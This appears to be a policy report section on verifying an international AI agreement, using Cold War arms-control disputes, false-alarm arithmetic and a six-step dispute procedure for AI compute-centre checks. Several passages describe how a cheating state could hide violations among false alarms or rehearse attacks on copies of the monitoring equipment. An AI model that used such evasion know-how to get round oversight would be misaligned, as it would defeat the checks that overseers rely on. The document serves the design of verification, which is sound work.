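On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The Americans measured it by hand and asked for a scan, which the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to park the railcar in a building inside the American compound, where inspectors and Soviet guards watched it together while their governments talked. The delay led the Soviet defence ministry to fine the plant for late deliveries. The Soviets put the fines at $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether the Americans would help to pay.

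On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that the railcar would leave immediately and that others would follow without scans. Peterson said that the Soviet Union was denying the United States its treaty rights. He ordered photographs and used a separate right to have the missile's canister opened. The inspectors saw three stages by torchlight, and this suggested an SS-25 because the SS-20 had two. The railcar left, and two more missiles left that day after inspections by hand.

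Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. According to the Federation of American Scientists, experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could do under the December memorandum. Scanning began by the end of the month.

Lifflander says that Washington called the events an "ambiguity" at the time, not a violation, but a presidential report in March 1993 listed them among six Soviet violations of the treaty. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, argues that none of the six was militarily significant and that most came from sloppiness or disagreements over procedure. Hafemeister had worked on arms control for the Senate committee that asked for the presidential report.

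The dispute stayed small because the inspectors had a second way to identify a missile when the first was unavailable, and both sides had somewhere to hold the railcar while they argued. An AI centre should have equivalents of both. To avoid the original problem, the two sides should also agree on a test for each instrument, so that neither can say an instrument isn't ready once it has passed.

These arrangements would not have been enough if Moscow had been hiding a banned missile. The American government found that Russia was violating the same treaty in every annual report from 2014 to 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). The dispute concerned a new cruise missile, and by then the treaty's inspection rights had expired. Russia said the missile's range put it outside the treaty and refused to let Americans inspect it, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says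 it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile at Heart of Nuclear* (2018). The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

### Who can settle a dispute

Treaties differ in whose agreement they require and how long they allow.

| Body | Who has to agree | Time limit | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Consultative Commission, under the 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions | Both governments | 30 days to answer a question about an explosion | Neither country has carried out such an explosion since the treaty entered into force |
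| Special Verification Commission, under the 1987 missile treaty | Both governments | None for a decision | Settled disputes over procedure, but not the one over the cruise missile |
| Executive Council, under the test-ban treaty | 30 of 51 members, to approve an on-site inspection | 48 hours to answer another state's question; 96 hours to vote on an inspection | Never used, because the treaty is not in force |
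| IAEA Board, then the UN Security Council | A majority of votes cast on the Board; then nine of the Council's 15 members, with no veto | None | Referrals include Iran in 2006 and 2026, and Syria in 2011 |

Commissions that need both governments' agreement work well on details. The Special Verification Commission began meeting in Geneva in June 1988 and spent much of its first 18 months on the inspections at Votkinsk and at Magna in Utah. It also dealt with an American complaint that the Soviet Union was moving missiles on their launchers, which the treaty allowed only at certain sites. The Soviets had openly reported nearly 200 such trips, and changed their practice after talks in the commission.

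The 1976 treaty, as published by the US State Department, gives the inspecting party up to a year after an explosion to ask the other party, through the treaty's commission, to clarify anything it declared. The other party must answer within 30 days, but its answer need not be convincing, and the commission cannot overrule it.

A government that does not want a settlement can hold out for years. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and Washington said it broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Moscow denied this until 1989, when Soviet policy changed, though the facts about the radar had not. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, then admitted that the radar was "a clear violation", and dismantling had begun by the time of the 1991 American compliance report, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. A government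 can also refuse to meet, as Russia did in November 2022 when it called off a meeting of the commission for New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

The test-ban treaty would be much faster. Once it is in force, a state that suspects a nuclear test can request an inspection, and the first inspectors should arrive within six days. Its weak point is that an inspection needs 30 votes in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Under the treaty banning chemical weapons, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Yet no member requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so a favourable voting rule does not mean that states will request inspections.

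The IAEA's Board can outvote an accused state, but enforcement depends on the Security Council. The Board referred Iran to the Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The Board referred Syria in June 2011 by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China opposed the referral, and the Council took no action.

A majority vote would be of little use against the United States or China, which can each veto a Security Council resolution. On a larger council, the result might depend on which had more supporters, and neither country would be likely to withdraw an important model just because 30 others had voted for its withdrawal. Requiring consensus would also fail, because the accused government could block any finding against itself.

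*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Executive Council that starts with only these two countries and could later admit others. The paper argues that an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to approve each change. That is a good reason to let two governments set the rules, but a council of two cannot rule against either member. The proposal therefore also supports each country's own efforts to check the other.

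The two sides can reduce the problem by leaving fewer decisions to a council. At Votkinsk, the treaty gave the inspectors the right to open the canister without a vote. An AI agreement could likewise make further checks automatic after an alarm and state what happens if someone misses a deadline. The governments would then need consensus only to change the procedure or settle the few remaining cases.

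### Most alarms will be false

If an AI centre reruns one of State A's recorded answers and gets a different result, the mismatch does not prove that A cheated. A cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in a chip's memory, a technician may have logged the wrong software version, or the checking program may have a bug. State B's machine may also have a fault, either accidental or deliberate.

Even a very low error rate produces many false alarms when there are many checks. Say the centre runs 10,000 checks a day and one honest record in 100,000 sets off an alarm. In a year, 3.65 million checks would produce about 37 false alarms. If there is also one real violation a year, and the checks catch it 95 per cent of the time, the share of alarms that are real is

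0.95 / (0.95 + 36.5) ≈ 0.025,

or about one in 39. A checking system can therefore catch nearly every violation and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm.

The share of alarms that are real would be much lower for checks that require judgement, such as an AI program that reads a sample of conversations and decides whether a customer was doing forbidden research. If the program wrongly flagged one legitimate record in 1,000, the centre would get ten false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 3,800 would be real.

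A cheat can take advantage of this. The number of false alarms varies from year to year, and with an average of 36.5, chance alone would produce 47 or more in about one year in 20. If A's cheating added five alarms a year, the total would reach 47 in only about one year in five, so B would usually see nothing unusual in the count. B might also have accepted so many innocent explanations that it no longer looked closely at new ones.

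B has a better chance of noticing a pattern in the alarms. Hardware faults tend to come from particular machines, and software errors often begin after an update. If alarms come from many machines but keep involving the same few customers, cheating becomes a more likely cause. James Baker set a similar standard for nuclear arms control in 1992, when he told the Senate that inspections should also detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. The centre should therefore record every alarm, including those it closes as faults.

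### Deterring a state that has to stay hidden

A state that secretly breaks an agreement usually wants its rival to keep complying, so it has to avoid discovery every time. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell call such a party a covert adversary. It is easier to stop than an open attacker, who can try again after each failure. Inspectors can deter it without making cheating impossible. If *p* is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty, *L* the harm the penalty does to the state and *G* the gain from cheating, a rational state will not cheat when the expected penalty, *pL*, is greater than *G*.

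If a violation has a 95 per cent chance of being penalised, the penalty needs to be only slightly larger than the gain from cheating. That chance, *p*, depends on B both detecting the violation and acting on it. If B dismisses 19 out of 20 alarms as faults and can't tell real alarms from false ones, *p* falls from 0.95 to less than 0.05, and the penalty has to be about 21 times the gain. Better sensors would do little to raise *p*, because detection is already close to certain, so B needs a better way to tell faults from cheating.

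Critics of this approach also point out that a state can buy copies of the equipment and practise its attack in secret until it rarely fails. This is a serious advantage, but the attack would still have to defeat the sensors, guards and record checks together, and the installed equipment may differ from the copies.

The formula also assumes that the state cares about the penalty. The threat of ending an agreement deters a government only if it wants to keep the agreement. Five annual findings against Russia did not save the 1987 treaty, perhaps because Russia valued the missile more.

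### From a repeated check to the two governments

An alarm should set off a fixed series of steps, starting with those that cost and reveal the least. For a mismatch in one of A's records, the steps and deadlines might be as follows.

| Step | What happens | Deadline | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the check | B's machine reruns the record | 1 hour | The alarm goes to step 2 |
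| 2. Use the other side's machine | A's machine reruns it | 1 day | The centre records a mismatch for A's machine |
| 3. Use a third machine | A neutral country's machine reruns it | 1 day | The alarm goes to step 4 only if A's machine also found a mismatch or A missed its deadline |
| 4. Disclose more | A brings repair logs, software records and neighbouring answers into the closed room | 7 days | A has broken the procedure, and the case goes to step 6 |
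| 5. Call a human assessor | An expert from a neutral country studies the evidence and reports "explained" or "unexplained" | 10 days | The mismatch counts as unexplained |
| 6. Refer to the governments | A and B negotiate | 14 days | A withdraws the model until they agree |

The whole series takes at most 33 days and an hour, but most alarms should end on the first day. If the repeated check gives the recorded answer, the centre logs a temporary fault and closes the case. If only B's machine keeps finding a mismatch, the record passes and technicians from both sides examine that machine. If only A's machine finds a match, the technicians examine A's machine and the case continues.

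Reruns are good at clearing false alarms caused by random faults. Suppose each of two further rounds of checking clears 90 per cent of the false alarms but none of the real ones. The 36.5 false alarms a year fall to about 0.4, and nearly three in four of the remaining alarms are real. But if half of the false alarms come from mistakes in A's logs, reruns on any machine will reproduce them. About 18 false alarms a year then survive both rounds, and only one alarm in 20 is real. More reruns would not clear these alarms, so A has to disclose more.

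Disclosure gives B a reason to raise alarms on purpose, because each one might give its machine more of A's data. Under this procedure, B's machine can't trigger disclosure alone. The extra records should stay in the closed room, and the assessor should send out only the one-word answer. A and B could agree on a list of assessors beforehand and choose one by lot, so neither can delay a case by rejecting every candidate.

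From step 4 onwards, a missed deadline counts against A because A controls the evidence. If silence ended a case in A's favour, A would have a strong reason to stay silent, much as Iran could hold back camera recordings from the IAEA. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation of procedure. B would then only have to show that A had missed the deadline, which both sides can check in the log, rather than prove what A was hiding.

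The opposite rule should apply when B causes the delay. If B's machine fails and B can't replace it within a day, the alarm should lapse, just as the visitors' broken instruments did not hold up a nuclear test. A single breakdown would do B little harm, because B could check a fresh sample later.

The last default is the hardest for A to accept, because B could refuse to settle and wait for A to lose its model. A has some protection, since a case normally reaches this stage only after two other machines have failed to clear it and the neutral assessor has failed to explain the mismatch. The penalty should affect only the model in question. Baker and colleagues warn against verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. B should therefore not be able to switch off A's chips when a deadline passes. If A refuses to withdraw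 the model, B can suspend its own commitments under the agreement.

Even within one government, officials may disagree about whether the other side has cheated. In 1987 six American agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit on nuclear tests, according to Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing. Ronald Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation, and George H. W. Bush reversed that decision in 1990. Hafemeister believes politics influenced the process. B's leaders may face similar pressure, which is another reason to have the machines and the assessor report before the politicians do.

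The agreement must also settle what happens to the model in the meantime. If A has not yet released it, A can keep holding it back, as the railcar was held at Votkinsk. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use would be far more disruptive, and almost all alarms are false, so A should normally keep such a model running until the last deadline. During that time, A must not delete any related records, and the centre should check more of the model's answers. If the alarm proves false, B could pay part of the cost of delaying a release.

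### How long can a dispute last?

Paul Nitze, who helped negotiate the 1987 treaty, told the Senate that effective verification meant detecting a serious violation in time to respond and "deny the other side the benefit". By that standard, a month-long procedure is acceptable only if it leaves B enough time to respond, and in AI that time may shrink.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which two countries stop developing more capable AI but keep adding computing power. The more chips a country has when it starts to cheat, the sooner its secret project reaches the capability level at which both stopped. This leaves the other country less time to respond, even though neither country's AI has improved during the pause.

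In the main example, computing power doubles every six months and one country begins the pause six months behind. At first it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but after two years of the pause it would need only 5.74. As the catch-up time shrinks, there is less time to respond to cheating, so the two countries need more monitoring to deter it. Monitoring eventually costs more than they gain from cooperating. This happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would postpone this point to month 31.8, and doubling the cost would rule out cooperation from the start.

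Gan presents the numbers as an illustration. They depend on assumed costs and benefits, and on how quickly one country learns from the other's research. But the reason for the shrinking response time is simple and plausible, and having less time to respond makes slow disputes more harmful. If settling an alarm used up one month of the response time, the countries would need a catch-up time of 7.89 months instead of 6.89. By straight-line interpolation, the catch-up time would fall to 7.89 months around month 15, almost four months before it fell to 6.89.

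The founding agreement could shorten the deadlines as computing power grows. If a dispute may use at most a tenth of the response time in Gan's example, it can last about 36 days at the start of the pause, which is enough for all six steps, but only 17 days two years later. Reruns already take about two days at most, so disclosure, the assessor's work and the governments' negotiations would have to take less time. A could prepare its logs in advance, and the assessors could live near the centre. The governments would have to negotiate faster or accept that the last default will apply more often.
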